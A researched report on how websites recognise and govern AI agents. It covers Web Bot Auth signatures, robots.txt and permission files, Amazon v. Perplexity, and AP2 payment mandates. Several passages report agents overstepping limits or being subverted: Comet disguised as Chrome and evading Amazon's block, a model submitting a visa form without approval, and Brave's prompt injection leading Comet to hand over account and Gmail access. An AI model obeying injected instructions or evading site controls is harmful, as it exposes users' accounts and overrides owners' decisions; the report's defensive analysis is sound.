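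Suppose an agent booking a clinic appointment stops at the CAPTCHA, and the patient solves it herself. She has shown that a person was there for twenty seconds. The agent then takes over again and books the wrong Thursday. The clinic could have used those twenty seconds to show her the appointment date instead of asking her to identify traffic lights.

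## Web Bot Auth and machine-readable site rules

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that lets an AI agent or other bot sign its requests, so a website can check who operates it. Websites can also publish rules for bots to read, as many have done since 1994 in a file called robots.txt. A clinic could use signatures to recognise an agent's operator, and a rules file to tell that operator's agents what they may book. Both measures need the operator's cooperation, because an agent can send unsigned requests or ignore the rules.

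### Why names and addresses fail

Most websites recognise bots by their user-agent strings and network addresses. Anyone can copy a user-agent string, and even an honest agent may be unable to identify itself with one. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) points out that an agent running in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, may have to present itself as Chromium so that pages display properly.

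IP addresses are harder to fake, and some operators publish lists of theirs. But many operators rent servers from a cloud company, so both companies list the same addresses, and little ties them to the operator. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but this is expensive, and the block may have a bad reputation from earlier use. Address lists don't help with an agent in the patient's own browser, because it uses her home connection.

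An operator could also agree on a password with each website. That works for a few partners, but not for an assistant that might visit any clinic in the country, and every additional website is another place where the password could leak.

### Signing a booking

Web Bot Auth uses a key pair instead of a shared password. The agent operator keeps a private key, which it needs to make signatures, and publishes a public key, which anyone can use to check them.

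Ed25519, one of the signature schemes in the draft's examples, uses points on a curve and a rule for adding them. It starts from a fixed, public point *B*. The private key is a number *a*, and the public key is the point *A* = *aB*, which is *B* added to itself *a* times. Nobody knows a practical way to compute *a* from *A*. To sign a message *M*, the agent computes a one-time number *r*, the point *R* = *rB*, a hash *h* of *R*, *A* and *M*, and the number *S* = *r* + *ha*. It sends *R* and *S* as the signature. The server checks that *SB* = *R* + *hA*, which holds because *SB* = *rB* + *haB*.

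The operator publishes its public keys in a file called a key directory, at a fixed path on its own domain. A signed booking might then look like this, with long values shortened and line breaks added:

```
POST /appointments HTTP/1.1
Host: clinic.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Content-Digest: sha-256=:CADM...Du0=:
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
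    created=1796115600;expires=1796115660;
    keyid="poqk...8r0U";tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:RdNF...YCCg==:
```

| Part of the request | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain where the clinic can find the operator's public keys |
| `Content-Digest` | A hash of the completed form |
| Names in brackets after `Signature-Input` | The parts that the signature covers: the method (POST), the website, the page, the form's hash and the operator's domain |
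| `created` and `expires` | The signature is valid for one minute from 9:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| `keyid` | A fingerprint of the public key, so the clinic can find the right one in the directory |
| `tag` | The label for Web Bot Auth signatures |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |

The agent writes out the value of each covered part, adds the times, fingerprint and tag, and signs the resulting text. The clinic's server rebuilds the text from the request it receives. If somebody changed the page or the form on the way, the server's text differs from the text the agent signed, and the check fails.

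The example covers more than Meunier and Major require. An agent's signature must cover the website's name or the page's full address, along with the pointer to the agent's keys. They recommend also covering the method and the page, but they leave the form's contents optional, because most automated traffic only fetches pages and a compulsory hash would make every agent hold its whole request in memory before sending it. That is sensible for crawlers, but it means a booking's signature can be valid without covering the appointment date. A clinic that relies on signatures should refuse any booking whose signature leaves out the form, and can use the protocol's standard reply to request a fuller signature.

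### How the server checks the signature

The server reads the headers, checks the tag and the expiry time, and looks for the public key. If it has no stored copy, it fetches the directory from the operator's domain over an encrypted connection and picks the key whose fingerprint matches. It can then reuse the directory for later requests.

The server must store each key together with the address it came from. Suppose a reseller publishes a key on his own website, and the clinic's server stores the key under its fingerprint alone. He can then sign a booking request with that key and name OpenAI's domain in the header. The server finds the key by its fingerprint, verifies the signature, and attributes the booking to OpenAI without checking OpenAI's directory.

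The check can also be inconclusive, for instance when the operator's directory is offline and the server has no copy of it. Meunier and Major call such a request unverified, and advise websites to treat it neither as trusted nor as forged. A clinic that blocked all unverified requests might turn away every user of an assistant whose operator had an outage.

Fetching directories also carries a risk, because the sender chooses the address. An attacker could direct the clinic's server to a machine on the clinic's internal network or to an enormous file, so the draft recommends limits on what a server will fetch. A small clinic will probably leave all of this to a company such as Cloudflare, which can check signatures before passing requests on.

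### What a valid signature proves

When the check succeeds, the clinic knows that somebody with a private key matching a public key in the operator's directory signed the covered parts of the request. It can recognise the operator next month even if the operator has changed servers or replaced its keys, because the directory's address stays the same. The clinic can also count the operator's bookings and has somebody to contact when one goes wrong.

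The signature does not identify the patient. Meunier and Major also state that it does not show whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A fraudster can register a domain, publish a key and sign everything he sends, and if the clinic blocks him, he can start again with another domain. The protocol is meant for honest operators who want websites to recognise them.

If a patient's agent sends a request to a clinic through a remote browser that another company runs, the browser company can add a signature that covers the agent's. The clinic can then tell that the browser company forwarded a request the agent had signed, but not that the agent had authorised the company to act for it. Meunier and Major leave delegation to other specifications, and some payment protocols already build on these signatures to record what a buyer has approved.

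Signatures also work poorly for limiting how many bookings each patient can make, because one operator may sign for millions of users. If the clinic allowed each operator two bookings a day, it would refuse the third patient who used ChatGPT that day. If the limit were much higher, the clinic could fail to distinguish a reseller using ChatGPT from the patients. OpenAI can tell its users' accounts apart, so the clinic's best response to fifty suspicious bookings may be to ask OpenAI to investigate.

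The clinic can't tell from a missing signature whether a request came from a person, an old bot or an agent whose operator doesn't want to identify it. Perplexity, for example, refused to label its shopping agent on Amazon.

### Copied signatures, stolen keys and privacy

Anyone who obtains a copy of a signed request can send it again until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of no more than 24 hours, which is still long enough to do damage. If the signature covers only the website's name, someone with a copy can also attach the signature to a different form on the same site. Encryption makes requests hard to copy in transit, as Meunier (2025) agreed in an early mailing-list discussion, but a copy could still leak from a server's logs or from a company that relays the traffic.

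Even an exact copy of a request can harm a clinic, because a repeated booking may take a second slot. To prevent this, the agent can include a nonce, a random value it uses only once, and the server can reject any nonce it has already seen. The draft makes nonces optional. The server has to keep a record of recent nonces, but the record can be short if signatures expire after one minute.

A stolen private key is more serious because the thief can sign new requests as the operator. The operator can respond only by removing the matching public key from its directory. Websites that have saved the directory will keep accepting the key until they fetch a new copy, and the draft's sample directory allows them to store a copy for 24 hours. The operator has no channel for warning them sooner.

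For most users, the signature reveals little beyond the name of their assistant. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a product, since websites could use a key tied to one person to track her. This protects a ChatGPT user because the same key signs requests for many other people. Somebody who runs her own agent on her own domain lacks this protection. One of the draft's examples has an agent at agent.alice.example, and every clinic, shop and council that received its signed requests could recognise Alice's domain.

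### Adoption up to December 2026

Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare published the first two Web Bot Auth drafts in April 2025, and the company announced the scheme in May. By November the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, had formed a working group. According to minutes from the IETF (2025), several participants at the group's meeting in Montréal that month asked what problem the drafts were supposed to solve, and the chairs skipped the detailed presentations to discuss that instead.

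The IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page lists April 2026 as the working group's target for submitting the technical specifications for approval, but the group missed that date. On 1 September 2026, it adopted the draft by Meunier and Google's Major as a working-group document. The group will use the draft as its starting point, but the IETF has not yet approved it as a standard.

Companies started using signatures without waiting for the IETF. Cloudflare's network checks them, and its post *The age of agents* introduced a category of "signed agents" that act for end users instead of for one company. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* gives ChatGPT's key directory as a sample entry in a list of signing agents. Amazon worked with Cloudflare on registering the keys of businesses that run agents on Amazon's AgentCore service. Some agents still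 send an older version of the Signature-Agent header, so developers must have built on the drafts before the format settled. Most web requests still carried no signature in September 2026, according to Meunier and Major.

### Agent cards

A signature doesn't describe the agent that sent it. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that operators also publish a card, a short file with the agent's name, a contact address, its purpose and the traffic a website should expect. The card can state whether a user triggers the agent's requests or the agent crawls by itself, and whether it follows robots.txt. If the robots.txt entry is missing, websites should assume the agent doesn't follow robots.txt.

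The rate expectation is of little use for forms. The sample card gives an average of 10 requests a second and a maximum of 100, which helps a website plan its server capacity. But the card has no entry for how many of those requests will be bookings, which a clinic with forty appointments needs to know.

The operator writes the card itself, so Guerreiro and colleagues warn websites not to treat its contents as verified behaviour. A website can, however, compare the stated rate with the traffic that arrives under the operator's signature. The latest version of the proposal, dated 27 October 2026, still lacks a fixed format for the rate, and the working group has not adopted it.

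### Robots.txt

Robots.txt lets a website give instructions to bots. The website's owner puts a text file at the top level of the site, naming bots and listing the paths that each may or may not visit. A clinic could use two lines to ask every crawler to stay away from its appointments page:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /appointments
```

The robots.txt convention dates from 1994, and the IETF published a formal specification, RFC 9309, in 2022. Compliance is voluntary. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, report that the large search engines have consistently followed the file, while scrapers often ignore it. They give no compliance rates, but their explanation is plausible. Search engines and websites both benefit when a site's pages appear in search results, so search engines have a reason to follow the owner's rules, but a scraper that only collects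 text gains nothing by following them.

An AI agent that books appointments has mixed incentives to follow a clinic's robots.txt file. Its operator wants clinics to keep accepting its bookings, but its user wants this booking now. The operator might also argue that robots.txt applies to crawlers and not to an assistant that opens one page because a patient asked. Even an agent that follows the file would get little guidance from it. A clinic can use robots.txt to tell agents to stay off its appointments page, but not to tell them that they may look up free slots and need the patient's approval before booking one.

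### A rule for a booking form

Marro and colleagues designed a file called agent-permissions.json for instructions of this kind. The website's owner publishes it at a standard path or links to it from a particular page. The file can contain rules about parts of a page, broader guidelines in plain English, and links to any programming interface that agents should use instead of the page. In the format, a clinic's rule for its booking form might look like this:

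```json
{
  "verb": "submit_form",
  "selector": "#booking-form",
  "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": {
    "human_in_the_loop": true,
    "rate_limit": {
      "max_requests": 2,
      "window_seconds": 86400
    }
  }
}
```

The verb names the action, and the selector identifies the form by its label in the page's code. The rule allows an agent to submit the form if a person confirms first and the agent makes no more than two submissions in 86,400 seconds (one day). The clinic could add a guideline that agents must show the patient the full date before asking her to confirm.

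Software can enforce the rule without relying on the model's judgement. An agent usually controls its browser through a separate program, which can check the file before each click or submission. Marro and colleagues wrote a Python library for this. If the State Department had published such a rule for its visa form, and Anthropic's test software had enforced it, the model could not have submitted the form through that browser without a person's approval. A model that can also write and run its own programs might still submit the form by another route.

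The plain-English guidelines are less dependable because the model has to read and follow them. A malicious website can also use them for prompt injection, so Marro and colleagues advise developers to treat the file as untrusted text.

The confirmation requirement lets the patient catch a booking for the wrong Thursday, but the clinic can't see whether she confirmed. The clinic also can't rely on each agent to count its own bookings, because a reseller could switch off that check or run fifty agents that each submit two bookings. It still needs to enforce a cap on its own server. If the bookings are signed, the clinic can see which operator's agents exceed the published limit.

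Marro and colleagues suspect that many agents would comply if websites gave them clear rules. They built working software for both websites and agents but did not test how often agents follow the rules. The proposal depends on the companies behind popular agent software making their agents check for the rules by default, as the makers of crawling software did with robots.txt.

### The gatekeeper objection

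A clinic that can verify a signature still has to decide which operators to accept, and it has no time to investigate what may be thousands of them. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose registries, which are lists of signing agents that a website can import. Critics fear that a few network companies will write the most widely used lists, and so decide which agents may use much of the web.

Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepts that signing each request is the right long-term approach. He objects that the design lets Cloudflare both judge agents and control their access to sites, which he says suits the company's business better than it suits an open web. Cloudflare's engineers co-wrote the drafts, its network checks signatures for its customers, and it reviews the bots that operators submit to its directory. PPC Land reports the growth in these submissions in *Cloudflare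 bot submissions grow 7 times since 2023 as review turns automatic*.

Participants at the Montréal meeting had broader worries. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, that checks which prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot has to identify itself, the shop can block it or show it different prices. Gillmor also argued that if websites keep trying to block bots and bots keep evading them even with signatures, signatures would mainly give well-funded operators preferential access. Alissa Cooper asked whether identity was a good stand-in for behaviour, since websites mostly care about what a bot does.

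The designers answer that nobody has to use a particular list. Slides that the IETF published for the same meeting describe the registry as "Not a single root of trust". Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) compares registries to address lists, which anyone can write and any website can import, and the company hopes for many competing curators. An operator can also sign without a registry, by publishing a key on its own domain, and send the signed request to a website that has no record of it. Meunier told the meeting that he also wanted to give bots fair access to the internet.

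The reply shows that anyone can publish a list, but small websites may all end up using the same one. A clinic that leaves its security to Cloudflare will probably accept Cloudflare's choices. A newcomer with a valid signature but no reputation may do no better than an unsigned bot. Mark Nottingham, who supports the effort, acknowledged at the meeting that reputations build up over time and could concentrate bot traffic among a few operators. The working group's charter requires the group to avoid architectural bottlenecks and address the effects on the openness of the web, but those duties don't bind the companies that run the lists. Permission files carry less of this risk because each website writes its own rules and any agent can follow them without registering.

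*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes an alternative. The working group gave it as much time as the signature draft at its July 2026 meeting. A bot's operator first meets the requirements of an organisation called an anchor, for instance by proving that it is a registered company, and receives a signed endorsement. The bot then gives the website, or a service working for it, a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the bot has a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof includes a value calculated from the endorsement, the service's domain and the current time period. If the bot tries to use the endorsement twice in that period, the value repeats and the service detects the reuse. Otherwise, the bot receives an anonymous credential that allows a limited number of requests.

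The shop could then cap the number of requests from each bot without being able to identify the one from Consumer Reports. But websites would lose the ability to block a particular operator or audit its behaviour. The Philadelphia police could have learned from such a credential that an approved bot sent the false tip, but not that Anthropic was the company to contact. Rescorla and Barnes also prefer a small number of widely accepted anchors, so that bots don't need a new endorsement for every website. Those anchors would be gatekeepers too, although they could not see which websites a bot visited.

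## Marketplaces that refuse buying agents: ticket bots and Amazon v. Perplexity

Ticket sellers have fought automated buyers for about twenty years. A program can reserve the best seats before the page loads for most fans, and its owner can resell them at a profit. In 2016 the US Congress passed a law against getting around a ticket seller's controls. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, seeking the broader power to refuse even an agent that buys one item for one customer.

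### Ticket bots and the BOTS Act

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act, covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people. It forbids bypassing a security measure or access control that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or keep its queue in order. It also forbids selling tickets obtained that way if the reseller took part in the evasion, could control it, or knew or should have known about it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, and state attorneys general can sue.

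Despite the Act's name, its ban does not mention bots. It covers a person who gets around a ticket limit by hand with twenty borrowed accounts, but probably not an AI agent that joins the queue once and buys two tickets for its user. The agent's position is less clear if it solves a CAPTCHA, because the CAPTCHA may be one of the controls that keep the queue in order.

The FTC first used the Act in January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers that it accused of buying more than 150,000 tickets with automated software, hidden network addresses and hundreds of fictitious accounts. The brokers settled for $31 million in penalties but had to pay only $3.7 million, or at most about $25 a ticket, which a broker could treat as a business expense.

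The next case came in August 2025, when the FTC accused Key Investment Group, a Maryland broker, of using 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets to one Taylor Swift concert with a limit of six per customer. That averages 5.6 tickets per account, so checking each account separately might have found nothing wrong. In September, the FTC and seven states accused Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, of knowingly letting brokers exceed the limits, which the companies deny. The FTC went to court on three occasions in the Act's first nine years.

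There is little evidence that the Act has reduced automated buying. Live Nation's president told the Senate in January 2023 that Ticketmaster had faced three times more bot traffic than ever before when tickets for Swift's tour went on sale. He was explaining a sale that had gone badly, and the figure covers attempts, not purchases. Still, it does not suggest that the Act had deterred brokers after six years.

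California's bot disclosure law, which took effect in July 2019, is narrow. It applies to someone who uses a bot to communicate with a person in California and intends to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity. The user must also aim to deceive the person about the content of the message in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. The law defines a bot as an online account whose activity is all or nearly all automated. A shopping agent working in an account that its owner also uses herself would rarely fit that definition, and it is trying to buy something, not to persuade someone else to buy.

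### How Comet places an order

Ticket brokers' bots take seats that fans wanted, but a shopper who uses an AI agent to reorder kitchen roll from Amazon usually takes nothing from anyone, and Amazon makes a sale. Amazon still objected when Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with a built-in AI agent called the Assistant.

Comet has three parts, according to EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity. The browser runs on the shopper's computer and is the only part that communicates with Amazon. The Assistant runs inside the browser. The AI models that choose each step run on Perplexity's servers.

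When the shopper asks for a 12-pack of kitchen roll, her browser fetches an Amazon page. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which reply with an instruction, such as clicking a button. The Assistant clicks, the browser sends the request to Amazon, and the process repeats on the next page. Her password stays on her computer. If she has logged in, the browser holds a cookie, a string of characters that Amazon uses to recognise her, and sends it with each request. Amazon receives an order from her account, her computer and her home connection.

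### Amazon's demand

In November 2024, Perplexity's earlier shopping feature placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which risked making returns difficult. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer Kaba (2025) writes that Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep its agents out of Amazon's store until the two companies had settled terms.

In August 2025 Amazon noticed that Comet was shopping in customers' accounts while using the user-agent string of Google's Chrome browser. Amazon's Conditions of Use require AI agents to identify themselves, but Perplexity refused when Amazon asked it to comply. Amazon blocked Comet on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got past the block, according to Amazon's complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

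On 31 October, Kaba demanded that Perplexity stop presenting Comet as Chrome, identify the agent, and respect Amazon's decisions about agents in its store. Perplexity could not expect to gain access by complying. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the user-agent string that Perplexity declined to use would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant.

Amazon sued on 4 November. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent off Amazon during the case. She found that Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity to enter password-protected accounts, even if the customers had. The order never took effect, because the courts put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, as Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues (2026) explain in *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*

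### Who "accesses" the site

Amazon relied mostly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, Amazon had to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or beyond what was authorised, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

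Amazon had a useful precedent on authorisation in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, decided in 2016 by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) cites the case for the rule that a platform may revoke another company's access even if users have agreed to it. Amazon had told Perplexity in writing to stop and had put up a block.

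On 4 August 2026, three Ninth Circuit judges overturned the injunction without deciding whether Perplexity had authorisation. They first asked whether Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers at all. The court read "access" to mean entering a computer, and Perplexity's servers had not entered Amazon's because they never communicated with them directly.

The judges then considered whether Perplexity had used the Assistant to gain access. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the judges described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person". The shopper was the person using the tool, and Perplexity did not gain access by receiving her screenshots and sending back instructions. The Power Ventures ruling did not settle the point, because the court there had assumed access and focused on authorisation.

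The judges also worried that if Perplexity's help made the access illegal, a customer who asked for that help might have committed a crime, because the CFAA has the same meaning in civil and criminal cases. Under the rule of lenity, courts resolve doubts about a criminal law in the defendant's favour. Amazon's second claim, under a similar California law, failed for the same reason, although California defines access more broadly.

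The path of the traffic probably does not show who is in charge. At the hearing, Amazon's lawyer argued that the shopper could not be acting alone, because the shopping would stop if the connection to Perplexity were cut. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* replies that Perplexity could ship a smaller model that runs entirely on the shopper's computer, and Amazon would object just as much. The post also points out that a browser's maker could send the browser commands that the user never requested. The traffic would still come from the user's computer, but most people would say that the maker was responsible.

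The court's reasoning also favours agents that websites find hard to recognise. A cloud agent contacts Amazon from its operator's servers, so the operator can rely less on the ruling. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises agent operators to avoid such direct connections. If they follow this advice, more agents will run in users' browsers, where their requests look like the users' own.

Ticketmaster won a 2007 case against RMG, a company that supplied brokers with ticket-buying software. Eric Goldman, a law professor, discusses the case in comments appended to McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. As he understands the murky facts, RMG passed the brokers' requests through its own network addresses to avoid blocks. He asks whether the Ninth Circuit's reasoning would have left Ticketmaster with claims only against the brokers, or whether Amazon could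 still beat Perplexity on some other legal theory.

### What the ruling left open

The judges limited their decision to access under the two computer-crime laws, on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether the result would change if an agent had more autonomy or its developer had more control over it. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) notes that they also did not rule on authorisation or the $5,000 loss. According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

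On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set terms for AI agents, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The lawsuit is back in the district court, where Amazon can seek better evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant or try other kinds of claims.

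A contract claim might work better for Amazon. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit concluded that the data company hiQ probably did not break the CFAA by collecting public LinkedIn profiles. Later that year the district court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ. Amazon would probably have to show that Perplexity, not just the shoppers, had accepted its terms. It could enforce those terms against the shoppers by closing their accounts, but it would lose customers.

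### Security, advertising and the shopper's choice

Amazon's security argument rests mostly on prompt injection. For example, a dishonest seller could hide instructions to agents in a product photo on Amazon. *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* describes an attack on Comet demonstrated by Brave, which makes a rival browser. In the demonstration, a user asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page, and hidden instructions on the page led the agent to give an attacker access to the user's Perplexity account and Gmail messages.

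Labeling orders from Comet's agent would have some practical value, even though the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and all browsers have security flaws. Amazon can't single out the agent's orders while they look like they come from Chrome. With a label, if researchers found a new flaw in Comet, Amazon could hold every order from its agent until the shopper confirmed it by text message.

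Amazon also complained that Comet makes its customers' experience worse. Kaba writes that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it does not offer to add a product to a delivery already on its way. The court considered this evidence weak and abstract. The shopper chose to use Comet, and she can stop if it makes bad purchases. Because the order is in her own account, she can also cancel it or return the goods, which would have been harder under Perplexity's 2024 arrangement.

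Kaba's letter does not mention advertising, but *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told* (Atkins, 2026) reports Perplexity's argument that Amazon wants to "bombard" users with ads and promote its own AI tools. SiliconANGLE (2025) also treats lost advertising as central to the dispute. Sellers pay Amazon for prominent places in its search results, and those places are worth little if an agent skips them. Amazon may be sincere about security and still have this second reason to keep agents out. A court would find it hard to separate the two motives because the same block serves both.

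The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a joint brief supporting Perplexity. *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) argues that a company should not be able to create criminal liability by sending a letter. Journalists and researchers use automated tools to check whether housing sites discriminate, for example, and a site under investigation would have every reason to send them such a letter. The brief cites a survey in which 167 researchers reported that more than 100 studies of the social network X had changed course, stalled or ended. Over half of those interviewed mentioned a fear that X would sue.

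EFF adds that under Facebook's and Amazon's broad view of the law, websites could forbid password managers and screen readers. These are good reasons to read a criminal law narrowly, but weaker reasons to say that a shop may never set conditions for an agent that places orders. An agent that spends money creates different risks from a researcher who collects prices. Amazon could write a rule that applies only at checkout, which would not affect the researchers.

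### When a label leads to a block

If Amazon blocks every agent that identifies itself, it keeps out only the agents that follow its rule. Perplexity kept Comet's access to Amazon by disguising it, while a competitor that labelled its agent honestly could have lost access the same day. The competitor's users might then move to Comet.

Suppose that half of all shops accept labelled agents, and that a disguised agent gets its order through nine times in ten. An operator that labels its agents then completes five orders for every nine completed by a rival that disguises them. To make up the difference, each of its orders would have to be worth 1.8 times as much (0.9 ÷ 0.5). If shops caught half of the disguised agents, the two operators would complete the same number of orders. But Amazon's block in August 2025 lasted less than a day, which suggests that detection is hard to maintain.

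For years, many websites have withheld features from browsers whose user-agent string they did not recognise, so the makers of new browsers copied the names of established ones into their own strings. Chrome's string still contains the names Mozilla, AppleWebKit and Safari. Vivaldi mostly presents itself as Chrome, and Brave often does something similar. Perplexity did what other small browser makers do, although those companies' browsers were not placing orders by themselves.

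Signed requests, such as those under Web Bot Auth, would make a label much harder to forge, but they would not give anyone a reason to use one. If a marketplace automatically refuses requests with a valid agent signature, a shopping agent is better off not signing its requests.

### Can websites reward honest agents?

A shop could respond by giving labelled agents better access than disguised ones. It might let them skip the CAPTCHA, order through a programming interface instead of clicking through pages, or place more orders a day. Agent operators would benefit, because an agent that reads structured data is faster and probably makes fewer mistakes than one that works from screenshots.

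eBay's rules are a useful test of how far marketplaces will go. Its user agreement already banned "automated means" of access without its permission. The version that took effect in February 2026 names buy-for-me agents and LLM-driven bots, and also "any end-to-end flow that attempts to place orders without human review", in the wording quoted by Value Added Resource's *eBay Explicitly Bans AI "Buy For Me" Agents*.

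The clause's new phrases are only examples of automated access, and eBay still forbids all automated access without permission. An agent therefore needs eBay's consent even if its user approves every order before it pays. Shopify, which hosts online shops for other businesses, was more permissive in the wording it added to its shops' robots.txt files in 2025. It objected to buying agents and to any process that completes a payment without a final review.

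eBay does make exceptions. CX Network's *eBay puts third-party AI agents on watchlist* reports that it closed its shopping-cart pages to automated agents, apart from Google's shopping bot. Its robots.txt file names Perplexity and Anthropic among the companies it blocks, according to EcommerceBytes' *eBay Bans AI Shopping Agents, Updates Arbitration Provision*. Better access is possible, then, but an agent does not earn it simply by being honest about what it is. Google's bot and a labelled Perplexity agent would both identify themselves, and eBay would admit only one of them.

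Amazon has even less reason to reward other companies' agents, because it has its own shopping assistants. One of them, Buy for Me, orders goods from other companies' websites for people using Amazon's app, and EcommerceBytes cites it as an example of the technology eBay now forbids. Amazon did invite talks with agent operators, and a negotiated agreement might give some of them reliable access. A large operator has the resources to negotiate with every major shop, but the developer of a small open-source agent doesn't, and must either accept being blocked or disguise the agent.

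The offer would be more convincing if a shop published it in advance. The shop could promise to accept any labelled agent that places no more than, say, five orders a day for each customer, and to block an operator only for breaking a stated rule. It could also require the shopper's approval before payment, perhaps through a payment system that records what a buyer has authorised. The BOTS Act is closer to this approach than Amazon's or eBay's terms, since it penalises people who evade a limit, whatever software they use. Buying two tickets through an agent that identifies itself does not in itself violate the Act.

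A clinic could make such a promise more easily than Amazon could, because it sells no advertising beside its list of open appointments and has no booking assistant of its own to protect. It could offer labelled agents a direct feed of open slots and let them book, as long as the patient confirms the date. Operators would then have a reason to label their agents, and the clinic would know which bookings to check with the patient.

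## Credentials that show what an agent was authorised to do

Delegation credentials record what a principal has authorised an agent to do. They can give a shop some evidence of whether the customer asked for the items in the cart, which an agent operator's signature does not. Payment companies have developed these credentials furthest, probably because a wrong purchase costs somebody a definite amount of money.

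### Google's payment mandates

Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. Delegation credentials in AP2 are called "mandates", and AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires two for each purchase. The shop gets a checkout mandate showing that the agent is authorised to buy the goods, and the companies that handle the card get a payment mandate showing that the agent is authorised to pay for them.

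When the shopper is present, a purchase has five steps:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a description of it, including the items and the total price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", such as a wallet app on the shopper's phone. Ordinary software must run this screen, not a language model.
3. The shopper reads the details and approves them, for instance with her fingerprint. The wallet app signs both mandates with her key.
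4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the company that stores her card details. That company checks the mandate and returns a payment token, which stands in for the card number.
5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the shop. The shop checks that she approved the cart it signed, and takes the payment.

Both mandates contain a hash of the shop's signed cart. If anyone changes the size or the price, the cart's hash will no longer match the one in the mandates. The shop and its payment processor also return signed receipts. In a dispute, the card network can use the hash to link the shopper's payment to the goods she approved.

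Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent operator may sign a mandate with its own key instead of the shopper's, after its software has asked for her approval. The operator must keep the key where the language model can't use it. A shop that accepts such a mandate relies on the operator's claim that it asked her, so the shop has to decide which operators to trust, much as it does with signed web requests.

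### Buying while the shopper is away

If a shopper wants her agent to wait until a price drops and then buy without asking again, she approves "open" mandates, which set limits on a future cart. They also contain the agent's public key, so nobody else can use them. When the agent finds something suitable, it signs "closed" mandates for that cart with its private key and sends them with the open ones.

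| | Shopper present | Shopper absent |
|---|---|---|
| What she approves | The finished cart | Limits on a future cart |
| Who signs the final mandates | The shopper, or the operator for her | The agent |
| What the shop can check | She approved this cart | The cart is within the limits she approved |

When the shopper is absent, the shop checks the signature on the open mandate, then checks that the agent signed the closed mandate with the right key. It compares the hash with its latest version of the cart and tests the cart against every limit. The shop must refuse the order if its software does not recognise a limit.

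The seller can also ask the shopper to make a choice herself. The documentation for an earlier version of AP2 gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets for at most $1,000, as close to the stage as possible. If three kinds of seat might suit her, the seller can ask her to choose one or sell her the cheapest that meets her conditions. A seller that asks will lose some sales but should have fewer unhappy customers.

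### A $199 pair of shoes

In AP2's sample purchase, the shopper's open mandates allow an agent to buy one pair of limited-edition gold trainers in a women's size 9, from one shop, for up to $200, within an hour. The agent finds the pair for $199. The shop confirms the item, the quantity and its own name, while the company that stores her card details confirms the payee and the amount.

If the agent puts a different $180 shoe in the cart, the shop must refuse it because it is not on the list of acceptable items, even though the price is under the ceiling.

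An agent can still buy the wrong shoe if the mandate allows it. The shopper may wear a size 8 but have approved a draft in which the agent wrote size 9. AP2 also does not require a list of items, so she may have set only a price limit, which lets the agent spend her $199 on any product in the shop. In both cases the signatures are valid and the purchase is within the limits, so the shop has no grounds to refuse it.

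The agent also drafts the list of acceptable items, and AP2's matching rule compares only their identification numbers, not their titles. A manipulated agent could put the gold trainer's title beside another product's number. The shopper would approve the familiar title, and the shop would accept an order for the other product. A wallet app could prevent this by looking up the number before showing her the title.

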